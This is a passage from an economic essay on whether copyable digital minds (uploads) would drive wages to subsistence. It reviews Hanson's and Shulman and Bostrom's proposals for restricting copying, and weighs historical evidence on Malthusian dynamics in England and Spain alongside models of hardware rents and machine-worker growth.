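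Giving the money to whoever would benefit most would not save the humans either, because copies would be much cheaper to support. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a choice between spending the same money on a day of life for a human and on a year for a copy. They conclude that to save the humans, a government would have to favour them over minds that matter just as much and need the money more, or limit how many copies people make.

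### Making people provide for each copy

Shulman and Bostrom test limits on copying by asking whether we would accept them for humans. Suppose people could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. Some would have far more children than they could support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom think human societies would respond by restricting reproduction, so it may be fair to restrict minds that can multiply like this. They want to protect welfare budgets and elections, but the restrictions would also affect wages.

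One proposed restriction is a bond, which would require parents to set aside enough money for a child's needs before creating it. This resembles the old expectation that a couple would have a home and a livelihood before marrying. At 5 per cent interest, a bond that covered a copy's running cost indefinitely would have to be twenty times its yearly cost. Someone with enough money to run a thousand copies for a year could post bonds for only fifty.

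The rule would work only if people had to use their own money. If a lawyer could borrow the money for the bond, invest it and repay the loan out of the interest, the rule would hardly restrain her, and lenders would have good reason to help her. Even a strict rule would only slow copying, because people could make more copies as they saved more. The wage could still eventually fall to the running cost, but each copy would then also receive interest on its bond, so its income would be about twice its running cost.

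Selection would continue under this rule, but an upload willing to live on almost nothing could no longer outnumber the others just by borrowing. The families that grew fastest would be the ones that saved and invested most successfully, which is close to what Hanson expects in the long run even without the rule.

### Quotas and bans

Shulman and Bostrom also mention a fixed number of permits to reproduce. The gap between a copy's wage and its running cost would then be a scarcity rent that went to whoever held the permits. Copies that held their own permits could live well, but if employers bought the permits and owned the copies, the copies would be as poor as under unrestricted copying.

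A quota would differ from a tax when technology improved. Suppose the productivity of legal work doubled. With a wage slope of 0.5, the number of copies under a fixed tax would quadruple and the wage would return to its old level. Under a fixed quota, the number of copies could not grow, so the wage would double. A quota can therefore prevent the return to subsistence for as long as the government keeps it, whereas the government would have to keep raising a tax to do the same. But the quota would reduce output more, and permit holders would earn far more than it cost to run another worker.

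Hanson thinks a ban would only postpone copying unless there were a world government or strong international agreements, because some country would eventually develop uploads. Even under a world government, he says, people might copy in secret and hide it with encryption. He also thinks delay would make things worse, because computers would keep improving and the first uploads would then run faster and be cheaper to copy. Billions of copies of the first few dozen might take almost all the jobs before anyone else could compete.

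### Hidden copies and rival countries

The more a restraint raises wages, the more an employer can save by breaking it. If the legal wage were ten times the cost of running a copy, an employer who secretly ran copies of himself would save nine-tenths of his wage bill. Hanson told io9 that minimum wage laws could force pay up, but that businesspeople would evade them with hidden copies of themselves, and that preventing this might take draconian enforcement. The copies would be unlikely to report an employer who shared their memories and values.

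A few hidden copies would barely lower the wage, however, because it depends on the total number of workers. If secret copying added a tenth to the workforce, the wage would fall by about 5 per cent. To bring it down to the running cost, lawbreakers would have to run a large share of the world's copies, which would take a great deal of hardware and power. They would also have to sell the work without anyone asking who had done it.

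The argument assumes that inspectors could find large secret workforces. Hanson calculated in 1994 that a brain running 260 times faster than a human's might need only about 16 watts if engineers could build mechanical computers on a molecular scale. A million such brains would use 16 megawatts, which a single data centre could supply. This estimate is speculative, and secret workforces would be easier to find if copies needed far more power.

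Countries that openly allowed copying would be harder to deal with. Hanson told io9 that a competitive em economy would select against places whose rules put them at a disadvantage, and that the few places friendly to ems would soon dominate the world. He suggested that such an economy might double every month. If a country with a thousandth of the world's output grew that fast while the rest stood still, it would match the output of all other countries combined in ten months. Its copies would also lower wages elsewhere by doing legal or accounting work remotely for foreign clients.

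Other countries could refuse to buy that work. They would have to give up cheap services and stop their own firms from buying them through intermediaries, while the boycotted country grew richer. A boycott might last if they feared that country more than they wanted what it sold, but each would gain by quietly dropping out.

### Why village customs lasted

English couples could also have broken with custom, yet late marriage lasted for centuries. Wrigley suggested that "societies are unwilling to allow matters to reach a Malthusian extreme". *Age at Marriage in England* quotes this remark but says it is hard to reconcile with Wrigley's own study of Colyton, a Devon parish, where the age at marriage fell before the plague of 1645–46 and then rose abruptly for women. Collective good sense may have played some part, but more ordinary reasons can explain much of why the custom lasted.

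Couples who married too early suffered many of the consequences themselves. They often had to live on a smaller holding or with less savings, and the woman lost her place as a servant. The lawyer in Hanson's example keeps her job when she copies herself, and lenders can pay for the copy.

It was also hard to marry or have children in secret. Horrell and colleagues describe a community that watched young people closely, expected abstinence and abhorred births outside marriage. Neighbours would notice a pregnancy, and employers could dismiss a servant for one. The people who disapproved often controlled the jobs and the land, so they did not need a police force. Nobody can see a mind being copied, although whoever controls the hardware could refuse to run the copy.

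Couples who broke the custom also gained ground slowly. A family line with three surviving children per generation instead of two would be about 26 times as numerous after eight generations, or well over two centuries. Even that assumes all the descendants kept the habit, when many married outsiders and took up local customs. An upload's copies would all start out with her attitude to copying, and they could multiply 26-fold within days if they had the hardware.

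A village's restraint also did not depend on every other village doing the same. The number of children in a Devon parish had little effect on wages in Yorkshire, because few labourers moved that far. This is probably why the custom could survive even though some parishes followed it much less strictly than others. Copies working over a network would share one labour market, so a single place that ignored a limit on copying could lower pay everywhere.

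### A single authority

Of these reasons, control of what workers need is the most likely to carry over to minds that can be copied. A landlord could decide who got a farm, and an authority that controlled the world's supply of advanced computers could decide who ran a copy. Its control would have to cover every country, or copying would move to the countries left out. It would also have to last, because even a short lapse could produce more copies than the authority would later be willing to shut down.

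A government that limited copying might have trouble keeping power if copies could vote. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a fast-growing population of digital minds would soon be an enormous majority, and democratic principles would entitle it to control public spending and property law. The copies could then vote to abolish the limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies should have to split her vote with them, so that nobody could win an election by making the most copies. This would protect existing voters, but each copy would have only a tiny fraction of a vote and might reasonably resent that.

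Their other idea is to create a supermajority of minds that have good lives and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design later generations of minds. This would reverse Hanson's selection argument, because copying that passes on values faithfully would also pass on a commitment to limit copying. Uploads who wanted to break the rule would still have an advantage if they could get hardware, but the majority could refuse to supply it.

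Shulman and Bostrom are less sure that it would be right to create minds this way. Parents already teach children to respect their elders and institutions, but many people would object to engineering a child's genes to guarantee that respect. If a copyable mind matters as much as a human with the same abilities and experiences, its makers need some reason for treating it differently. The minds' approval of the arrangement might help justify it, but that justification is weaker because their makers would have designed them to approve.

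The supermajority would also have to exist before unrestricted copying became widespread. If the first country to develop copyable minds let them multiply freely for a few months, those minds might outnumber any later designed to uphold a limit.

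## How strongly population growth held down wages before 1800

Hanson's argument and the hope of restraining copies both assume that population growth held down wages in farming societies. There is good evidence that more people meant lower wages, but much weaker evidence that higher wages made populations grow. Some economic historians doubt that farming societies were in a Malthusian trap at all.

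### Six centuries of English records

Much of the evidence comes from the study of England that Bouscasse and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

Bouscasse and colleagues measure wages by the daily pay of unskilled building workers, which Gregory Clark compiled and adjusted for prices. They chose builders because builders took jobs fairly freely, whereas many medieval farm workers were unfree peasants who owed labour to a lord. Most people worked in farming, so builders' pay might not represent everyone's, but Clark's wages for farm labourers and skilled craftsmen moved in much the same way. Bouscasse and colleagues got similar results when they used those wages instead, with some differences in the earliest decades.

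The population figures are good from 1540, when historians can use parish registers, and much worse before that. For the earlier period, Clark estimated a common trend from the records of individual villages and manors and from small payments called tithing pennies. The trend shows rises and falls but not the total population, so Bouscasse and colleagues had to assume a range for the total, with a peak before the Black Death of anywhere between about 4.5 and 6 million. They could not use Clark's finished population series because he had built assumptions about productivity into it, and they wanted to measure productivity themselves. Stephen Broadberry and his co-workers estimate a substantially lower early population, and their figures have long gaps, including one from 1450 to 1522. Bouscasse and colleagues got very similar results for productivity with those figures.

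A daily wage also leaves out how many days people worked, which matters a great deal for their income. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated that the working year shrank sharply after the Black Death, returned to its old length by the early seventeenth century and then grew far beyond it. Earlier estimates by Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf show only modest changes. Direct counts by other historians, for 1400 to 1600 and 1760 to 1830, fit the larger swings better, but the question remains open.

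When Bouscasse and colleagues plotted wages against population in England, the points moved along a single downward-sloping line for more than three centuries. Between 1250 and 1300, the population rose and wages fell. From 1300 to 1450, a period of frequent plagues, the population halved and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered, and by 1600 wages had fallen again. By 1630, population and wages were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

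### What the Black Death did to wages

The slope of that line is the wage slope α, but fitting a line through the points is an unreliable way to measure it, because wages also affect population and the points reflect both effects. In *Malthus in state space*, a study of England from 1540 to 1870, Lee and Anderson (2002) call this a serious statistical problem and add that unrecorded changes in health or in employers' demand for labour can distort the figures.

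The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, offers a way around the problem because the deaths it caused had little to do with that decade's wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s and divided the proportional change in wages by the proportional change in population. They skipped the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 had capped wages at their pre-plague level and may have worked for a few years. They found a wage slope of 0.70, so one per cent more people meant wages about 0.7 per cent lower.

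This estimate assumes that the plague affected wages far more than anything else did in those twenty years, which seems reasonable for a disaster of this size. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that population shocks at the time of the Black Death cut the population by 32 per cent. With a slope of 0.70, a loss of that size raises wages by about 31 per cent.

The slope does not fit the longer swing as well. It implies that halving the population should raise daily wages by about 62 per cent, but between the 1270s and the 1440s they rose by 161 per cent. Fewer working days can account for much of the difference. On Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, yearly income rose by only 70 per cent over the same period, which means people worked about a third fewer days. Half as many people each working a third fewer days would supply a third as much labour, which should more than double wages. If the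 working year hardly changed, as Clark and van der Werf thought, the slope must have been steeper or something else raised wages.

According to *The Malthusian Trap*, Ronald Lee had estimated a steeper slope of about 1.6, with 10 per cent more people lowering wages by 16 per cent. At that slope, halving the population would triple wages, so the rise that England actually saw lies between the two predictions. On either estimate, population growth lowered wages substantially.

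Land's share of income equals the wage slope multiplied by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily farmers can use more of one input in place of the other. Bouscasse and colleagues take 0.66 as a plausible value for this elasticity, so a slope of 0.70 implies that landowners received about 46 per cent of income. The share would be 70 per cent under the simplest production function, which assumes an elasticity of 1. When extra workers are a poor substitute for extra land, wages can fall steeply as population grows even if rent takes a modest share of income.

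In the version with capital, land has a weight of 0.54 and capital 0.23, so the wage slope is 0.54/(1 − 0.23), again 0.70. As a check, Bouscasse and colleagues also estimated the slope from all six centuries together, using the population equation to account for how population responds to wages. This gave almost the same history of productivity.

### Zero productivity growth before 1600

Once we know the slope, we can use the wage equation to work out productivity, which is the part of wages not explained by the number of workers. England had the same wages and population in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity had grown very little. If farming had improved much in between, the same number of people would have earned more.

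Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth averaged zero from 1250 to 1600, with a likely range of -1 to 1 per cent a decade. It then averaged about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. Growth most likely began in the decade from 1600, but in their simple model the probability that it began before 1640 is only 59 per cent, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73 per cent.

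Average productivity growth of zero does not rule out slow improvement. Michael Kremer's figures for world population imply that productivity grew by about 0.4 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within the range. Over 34 decades, that rate would raise productivity by about 15 per cent, which is hard to detect when plagues doubled wages.

Others read the English record differently. Clark's productivity series, which he built from wages, rents and returns on capital, is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and Robert Allen estimates that it rose 162 per cent in farming alone. Clark later corrected an error that had produced a sudden drop in the 1540s and accounted for part of the difference. His series also has large swings before 1600 that he found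 hard to explain.

The centuries before 1600 are the best period in which to look for Malthusian dynamics, because without steady productivity growth wages could not stay permanently above the subsistence wage. Any rise in wages should have come from a fall in population and faded as population recovered, which is what happened in England between 1350 and 1630. However, Bouscasse and colleagues calculated productivity from the same wage and population data, assuming that employers paid workers roughly what they produced, so their estimate of zero growth does not independently confirm the model. If lords gradually lost the power to underpay people, for instance, their figures would show this as rising productivity.

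Population growth could still cancel most of the effect of higher productivity on wages after 1600. Between 1730 and 1800, English wages fell slightly while productivity rose. Economic historians call this period Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who blamed employers for keeping the gains from early industry. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause to the rapid growth of the workforce. Allen also thought wages could not have stagnated without that growth, but he thought slow investment contributed too.

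### How little births and deaths responded

None of this evidence shows that population grew because wages were high. If disease killed half a country's people, wages rose, and the population then recovered for reasons unrelated to wages, the points would still move along the same line. Wages return to subsistence by themselves only if the population response γ is above zero, and γ is much harder to measure.

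Bouscasse and colleagues estimated γ, the response of population growth to income, in a model that has separate terms for plagues and for other disturbances to population. Their estimate was 0.03 if the working year never changed and 0.09 if it changed as Humphries and Weisdorf believe. They report that a doubling of income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, though the lower estimate of γ implies about 2. Wages rose by 161 per cent between the 1270s and the 1440s, which with a γ of 0.03 raised population growth by only 3 percentage points a decade.

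The length of the working year changes γ because it changes how much income rose. If people took part of their gains as time off, their income rose by 70 per cent rather than 161 per cent. The same extra population growth then came from a much smaller rise in income, so a given rise in income must have had a larger effect.

Assuming a constant working year, γ could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.06 to 0.12. That range includes zero, which would mean population did not respond to wages. With a varying working year, the range is 0.05 to 0.14, so the evidence for any response depends on accepting the disputed figures for days worked.

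The parish records that Kelly and Ó Gráda studied, where births rose by 2 to 5 per cent after a 10 per cent rise in wages, give some independent support for the higher figure. England had about 27 births a year for every thousand people around 1650, according to *The Malthusian Trap*, so the rise in wages would have added roughly 0.5 to 1.4 births per thousand each year. That would have raised population growth by only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points a decade, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.06 to 0.14. The lasting response of births was probably smaller, since the effect faded after a couple of years, but the calculation leaves out any fall in deaths, which would have raised growth further.

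Bouscasse and colleagues also asked whether such a weak response could explain the population boom after 1750. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Starting from the 1740 figure, they used actual wages and working days in the population equation, with no other disturbances, and reproduced most of the increase. This gives only limited support for the model, because they had estimated γ partly from those same decades. Daily wages rose only modestly in that period, so most of the extra income in the calculation came from people working more days a year.

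Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, reached a different conclusion about England. They agree that English wages had no lasting upward drift until the end of the eighteenth century. But they found no positive check, and they found that the preventive check had broken down by the middle of the seventeenth century. If they are right, births and deaths did not keep wages from drifting upwards in the last century and a half of that period.

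The population's long failure to recover after the Black Death raises a similar doubt. In 1400, English workers were better paid than they had been for generations, yet their numbers were still falling. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to harmful shocks, which they estimate hit the population from the early fourteenth century until about 1500. This is plausible, since plague kept returning. But with a model that can attribute any shortfall in population to a shock, it is hard to distinguish a weak response to high wages from a strong one that disease kept overwhelming.

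The value of γ can also change. Richer people began having fewer children in the late nineteenth century, possibly because education had become more valuable and women had more say in their marriages.

### How long it took wages to fall back

The two slopes together determine how long a gain in wages lasts. Without further shocks or inventions, the gap between the population and its resting point shrinks each decade by the wage slope times γ, which is αγ/(1 − β) when α and β are the weights of land and capital. The share of the gap that is left is therefore multiplied by 1 − αγ/(1 − β) every decade, and the half-life is the number of decades until it reaches one half:

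half-life = log 0.5 / log(1 − αγ/(1 − β))

With a wage slope of 0.70 and a γ of 0.03, the product is 0.021, so about 2 per cent of the gap closes each decade and half closes in about 330 years. Bouscasse and colleagues report 356 years. The difference is due to rounding, since a γ of 0.0275 gives their figure. If the working year can vary, the half-life is 115 years. Wages return at the same pace as population.

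Small changes in γ greatly affect how fast wages return to subsistence. At 0.12, the top of the range for a constant working year, the half-life would be about 80 years. At zero, wages would never return to subsistence, and at the bottom of the range they would move further away from it.

Earlier estimates are just as far apart. Bouscasse and colleagues quote a half-life of 107 years from Lee and Anderson and 431 years from Crafts and Mills. *The Malthusian Trap* describes the 107 years as the time England took to recover halfway from the Black Death, but Lee and Anderson's data begin in 1540, and their figure is a calculated rate of return, like the others. If it goes with Lee's steeper wage slope of 1.6, γ is only about 0.04. The half-life is then fairly short because extra people lowered wages so much, rather than because population growth responded strongly to wages.

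*Taking Malthus seriously*, an article on the economics site VoxEU, gives a much faster estimate. It uses population and income figures for 17 European countries between 900 and 1870 to measure how quickly each country closed the gap to its resting point. It reports rates of 2 to 3 per cent a year across different periods and groups of countries, and half-lives of 11 to 12 years. These figures are inconsistent, because a gap that closes by 2 to 3 per cent a year takes between 23 and 35 years to halve, and a half-life of 12 years would need a rate of about 6 per cent.

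| Estimate | Half-life | Share of a gap left after a century |
|---|---|---|
| Crafts and Mills, England | 431 years | 85% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, England, constant working year | 356 years | 82% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, England, varying working year | 115 years | 55% |
| Lee and Anderson, England | 107 years | 52% |
| VoxEU, 17 European countries | 11 to 12 years | under 1% |

A century after the Black Death, England's population was still about half its earlier size, which is hard to reconcile with the fastest estimate. Repeated plagues could explain some of this, but they would have had to undo a nearly complete recovery every generation. Errors in the data may also have made recovery look faster than it was. If the estimate of a country's population in one century is too low, a more accurate estimate for the next century will look like a rapid recovery.

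The slowest estimates do not fit well either. England's population was about half its 1300 level in 1450 and had returned to that level by 1630. If the 1300 level was the resting point, a half-life of 356 years would have closed only 30 per cent of the gap in that time, and one of 115 years about two-thirds. The resting point may have been higher, and decades with little disease would have helped, but a half-life of around a century seems the best guess for England. *Speed of convergence in a Malthusian world* (Deseau, 2024) asks whether the tendency to return, which economists call homeostasis, was weak or strong. By any of the English estimates it was weak, so if a ploughman's wages rose after a plague, his grandchildren could expect to keep most of the gain.

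### Spain after the expulsion of the Moriscos

In 1609 the Spanish crown began expelling the Moriscos, descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity. They made up nearly a third of the Kingdom of Valencia's population, about 130,000 of 405,000 people. They were concentrated in particular places, so some districts lost much of their population almost at once while keeping the same amount of land. As with the plague, economists can treat this as a change in population that wages did not cause.

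*Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era* (Chaney and Hornbeck, 2016) tests the model using the 1609 expulsion of the Moriscos. In the districts where they had lived, total output fell and output per head rose, as the model predicts when fewer people work the same land. The model also predicts that output per head should have lost this gain as the population recovered, but that took until as late as 1786, 177 years after the expulsion.

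The delay is more surprising than England's slow recovery because Valencia's empty districts could have refilled through migration from elsewhere in Spain as well as births. Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that extractive institutions and cultural differences may have slowed resettlement. If a lord took most of what the extra land produced, for example, a district could have high output per head but offer little to a poor family considering a move there. Population would then respond weakly even if people were keen to move or marry for better pay, because their own pay would have barely changed.

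Something similar happened in neighbouring Aragon, which expelled its Moriscos in 1610. Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche's *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l'expulsion des Morisques d'Espagne, 1610-1800* describes how the authorities offered cheap plots to fill the empty villages. Far fewer settlers came than Moriscos had left, so there were more houses and fields than takers.

Valencia supports the same half of the model as England. Fewer people on the same land produced more each, and the population took generations to recover. Valencia is weaker evidence about wages, because Chaney and Hornbeck measured output per head rather than what labourers earned.

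### Did better technology make countries richer or more crowded?

Even if wages returned to subsistence slowly, they should have reached it after enough centuries. Countries with better land or better tools should then have had larger populations, but not higher incomes per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500.

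Comparing technology and population density across countries would not show which caused which, because a crowded country might invent more. "Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch" (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) therefore uses differences in land productivity and technology that did not result from a country's population or income. Better land and more advanced technology significantly raised population density, but their effects on income per head were not statistically significant. In this sample, then, the benefits of technology mostly went into supporting more people.

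Their result is the best evidence that the trap operated outside north-west Europe. However, economists have only rough estimates of average income in the year 1000, which makes real differences between countries harder to detect. The lack of a significant effect on income is therefore less persuasive than the clear effect on density. The comparison also cannot show how quickly a gain in wages disappeared, but the lack of a significant effect on income is easier to reconcile with the shorter English estimates of the half-life, unless the differences in technology were already very old. With a half-life of 115 years, only about 5 per cent of an inventive country's gain in wages would be left after 500 years, which is too little to notice. With a half-life of 356 years, 38 per cent would be left.

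### The case against the trap

Most economic historians used to think medieval economies were Malthusian. Nefedov (2014), in *Modeling Malthusian Dynamics in Pre-industrial Societies*, writes that many came to dispute this after Lee and Anderson published their results in 2002. If half the effect of a disturbance remained after a century, and new plagues, wars and harvest failures struck in the meantime, then wages at any given time might have reflected recent disasters more than a level to which they were returning.

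Other sceptics point to societies that prospered for a long time. Jack Goldstone called such periods "efflorescences", and his examples include ancient Greece and Rome, China under the Song dynasty, the Islamic golden age and Holland's golden age. Some lasted several hundred years, which is hard to explain if population growth always cancelled out the gains. Karl Gunnar Persson used such episodes as evidence against the model in his 2008 article "The Malthus Delusion".

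Spain's history raises a further difficulty. Prados de la Escosura, Álvarez-Nogal and Santiago-Caballero, in *Growth Recurring in Preindustrial Spain*, estimated yearly output and population for nearly 600 years and found long phases in which output per head grew and others in which it shrank. Population and output per head tended to move together, whereas in the Malthusian model one falls as the other rises. They think Spain was a frontier economy, with plenty of land still to bring into use. If so, α in the wage equation would be close to zero there, and extra people would hardly have lowered wages. Growth collapsed in the 1570s, and a period of sluggish growth and high inequality followed.

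Goldstone's and Persson's examples are weaker evidence against the Malthusian model than they seem, because steady productivity growth can hold wages above subsistence even in that model. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that, with a γ of 0.09 and a weight on land of 0.49, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade eventually doubles wages, and growth of 6 per cent a decade quadruples them.

Wages would take centuries to get close to the new level, because they approach it with the same half-life as before. With productivity growing by 3 per cent a decade, they would be about 40 per cent higher after 115 years and about 67 per cent higher after 230. People would feel prosperous for many generations. If invention then stopped, wages would drift back down over several more centuries, and a historian might see a golden age followed by a long decline.

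Long periods of prosperity need not refute a Malthusian model that allows wages to stay at several times subsistence for centuries, but such a model predicts much less about any particular place than Malthus thought he could. It can accommodate stagnation, a golden age or a slow decline, depending on what happened to productivity, which economists infer as a residual from wages and population. Evidence against this version would have to come from a place where the population grew for several centuries on limited land, wages did not fall, and independent evidence showed that productivity had not improved. Spain does not meet that test if it had land to spare, but it does show that the model needs a fixed factor that is scarce.

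The evidence therefore supports a weak Malthusian trap. More people on the same land lowered wages considerably, and over many centuries better technology made populations larger much more reliably than it made them richer. But wages fell back towards subsistence slowly enough that a plague, or a steady run of modest improvements, could keep them above it for several lifetimes.

### Why land mattered less after 1760

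Population growth held down wages even less in the early industrial period, although people had not yet started having fewer children in response to higher incomes. The main reason was coal. In 1560, people, draught animals and firewood supplied about 88 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales, and all three needed land, for food, fodder or trees. By 1850, coal supplied 92 per cent of a total that was 28 times as large.

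Land then became a much less important input. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that its weight in production fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860. They infer this mainly from land rents, which rose only modestly while labour and capital grew very rapidly. If land had still been the main constraint on production, rents would probably have risen more. Each extra worker therefore lowered wages by less, and the half-life rose to 240 years if the working year is allowed to vary, or 560 if it is held constant.

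In the version where the working year varies, productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually raise wages 18-fold with land's weight at its 1860 value of 0.22, compared with fourfold at its weight before the Industrial Revolution. This calculation keeps γ at 0.09, so births and deaths respond to income as they did in Malthus's day, and the result does not depend on families becoming smaller. The change in energy supply alone could have freed wages from most of the downward pull of population growth.

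## What changes when a new worker takes seconds to make

English labourers could keep a rise in wages for generations because population growth responded weakly to income. Copies could multiply fast enough to erase the same rise within months. They would need machines to run on, so the number of workers would soon depend on how fast factories could build hardware. Until the factories caught up, the owners of existing machines could charge the copies nearly everything they earned.

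### How quickly copying would use up a rise in pay

When productivity grows steadily, the logarithm of the ratio of the wage to subsistence settles at μ/(αγ), where μ is productivity growth, α is the wage slope and γ is the population response. For England, where γ was about 0.09 a decade, Bouscasse and colleagues calculated that productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade would eventually double wages.

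Nobody has measured γ for copies, so any figure has to be invented. Let α be 0.5, and suppose that the number of copies doubles each month when pay is twice the running cost. That makes γ equal to 1 a month, or 120 a decade, which is about 1,300 times the English value. The gap between pay and the running cost then closes at a rate of αγ, or 0.5 a month, and its half-life is about 1.4 months. (The half-life formula for England moves in whole periods. With monthly steps it gives one month.)

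Suppose an invention doubles everyone's pay overnight. Copies would still earn about 41 per cent more than their running cost after 1.4 months, but less than 0.2 per cent more after a year. An English labourer's descendants would still earn 41 per cent above subsistence after 115 years, because that is the half-life of their pay gain.

If inventions keep coming, pay never falls all the way back. Where it settles depends on how fast productivity grows:

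| Workers | Time for productivity to double | Where pay settles |
|---|---|---|
| English labourers | about 230 years | about 2 times subsistence |
| Copies | about 230 years | 0.05% above the running cost |
| Copies | 1 year | 12% above the running cost |
| Copies | 1 month | 4 times the running cost |

Whether fast copying keeps workers poor depends on the ratio of productivity growth to copying speed, which we can read as the half-life of a rise in pay divided by the time productivity takes to double. When the half-life is much shorter than the doubling time, as in the second and third rows, copies earn little more than they cost to run. When the two are similar, copies can do as well as English labourers did, or better.

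The formula might even describe copies better than it describes the farm workers economists developed it for. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English wages adjusted so slowly that by 1860 the long-run wage was more than five times what people actually earned. Copies would get close to their long-run pay within a year.

The last row of the table, however, requires a nearly impossible increase in the number of copies, which has to grow at a rate of μ/α for pay to hold steady. If productivity doubled every month, the number of copies would have to quadruple every month. After a year there would be about 17 million times as many, each needing a machine.

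### When copies compete for machines

Suppose a copy in some trade earns 100 × (N / 1 million)^−0.5 dollars a day, where N is the number of copies at work. A machine that can run one copy costs 5 dollars a day to provide, including power and upkeep, and a builder in a competitive market would rent it out for that price. There are only 1 million machines at the moment, so each copy earns 100 dollars a day.

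Anyone who holds the saved state of a suitable mind can start another copy in seconds, so people who want to run copies bid the machine's rent up to nearly 100 dollars. The copy is then at subsistence, although its pay has not fallen, because its running cost has risen to match its pay. The machine's owner collects 95 of the 100 dollars as scarcity rent.

People build more machines to collect that rent, since a machine that costs 5 dollars a day to provide earns 100. Each new machine lets another copy work, which lowers pay and therefore rent. Building stops at 400 million machines, where pay is 5 dollars a day and another machine would only cover its cost.

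| Machines | Pay and rent per day | Scarcity rent per machine | Scarcity rent on all machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $95 | $95 million |
| 4 million | $50 | $45 | $180 million |
| 25 million | $20 | $15 | $375 million |
| 100 million | $10 | $5 | $500 million |
| 400 million | $5 | $0 | $0 |

The total scarcity rent peaks at 100 million machines, so a single company that controlled every factory would stop building there, and pay would stay at twice the cost of running a copy. The copies would gain nothing from the higher pay, because the company would charge them 10 dollars. Competing builders would keep building until there were 400 million machines, because each would ignore how its machines lower everyone else's rent.

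Bidding up the rent could take days, but going from 1 million to 400 million machines takes between eight and nine doublings. That is nearly nine years if factories can double the stock every year and under nine months if they can double it every month. A faster way of copying minds would not speed up the building. Once copying takes seconds, γ measures how quickly people build hardware when it rents for more than it costs, and depends little on how quickly anyone can make a new worker.

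Hardware resembles farmland in that its users multiply, compete for it and drive up the rent. But nobody in 1300 could manufacture more land, so population growth could keep rents high for as long as it lasted. High rents for machines lead factories to build more of them, so the high rents last only until supply catches up with demand. A labourer without land could also work for wages on someone else's, but a copy cannot run without a machine.

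Pay falls as copies multiply only because some other input does not grow with them. In the simplest production function, with α at 0.5, the owners of that input receive as much in total as the workers do, which would be 100 million dollars a day with 1 million machines and 2 billion with 400 million. Machine owners do well while machines are scarce, but once building stops, the gain goes to whoever owns the input that is still scarce.

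Copies could be at subsistence even if nothing else were scarce. Suppose pay stayed at 100 dollars however many copies there were, so that α was zero. A farming population in that position would grow without limit and stay well off, because its members would not have to compete for anything. Copies would still have to compete for machines. As long as machines were short, they would pay 100 dollars in rent and keep nothing, although their work was as valuable as ever. The value of α therefore affects how low pay goes, but not whether copies keep any of it. (A copy that owned its machine would keep the rent, and so might some of the owners of a template that nobody could match.)

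Human workers in the same trade do care how low pay goes, and how soon. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) compares two ways computers might take over all work. If the software arrives first and computing power is scarce, firms automate a job only once it is worth the computing power it uses. Wages then move smoothly, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the software arrives last, firms automate each job as soon as the software can do it. A group of workers then takes a sudden pay cut when software can do the last task that only that group could do.

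In the example, suppose 400 million suitable machines already existed, each doing work worth little more than 5 dollars a day, when someone made the first copyable lawyer. Their owners could switch them to legal work almost at once, and a human lawyer's pay could fall from 100 dollars a day to about 5 within weeks. This supports Hanson's 1994 warning that delaying uploads while computers get cheaper would make the arrival of uploads more disruptive.

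### Hanson's model of a whole economy

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson asked what would happen to wages and growth if machines could do everything human workers do. He used a standard model of economic growth and assumed that investors could produce any kind of capital instantly. The number of machine workers therefore jumps to whatever employers want. In the population equation, this means γ is infinite.

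Output in the model depends on the general level of technology and on three inputs: labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, including factories and people's education. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. Hanson gives labour a weight of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. He assumes that each year the human population grows by 1.5 per cent and general technology improves by 1 per cent, and that the price of computers halves every two years.

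At first, computers are so expensive that investors earn more by using them as ordinary computers than as workers. Humans do all the labour, and their wages rise along with output per person. The economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year, which is close to the historical rate. Eventually computers become cheap enough for investors to build machine workers, and they keep building them until the last one earns only what its hardware costs. A human doing the same work earns no more than that, so human wages now fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. The economy now grows by 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months.

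Hanson's equations imply that in each year after the change, output rises by about 57 per cent, the number of machine workers more than doubles and pay per worker falls by about 29 per cent. He described the same pattern for uploads in 1994, with more wealth shared among many more minds.

Hanson's model has no land, but diminishing returns limit growth in a similar way. The three weights add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71 per cent. Hanson assumes this because otherwise growth would speed up for ever. The assumption implies a missing input, which he does not identify. When he raises the weights by a fifth, making the missing input less important, the economy doubles in less than six months, but wages fall exactly as fast as before. Wages in the model fall because the hardware that competes with workers is getting cheaper, while crowding on a fixed input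 only slows the economy's growth.

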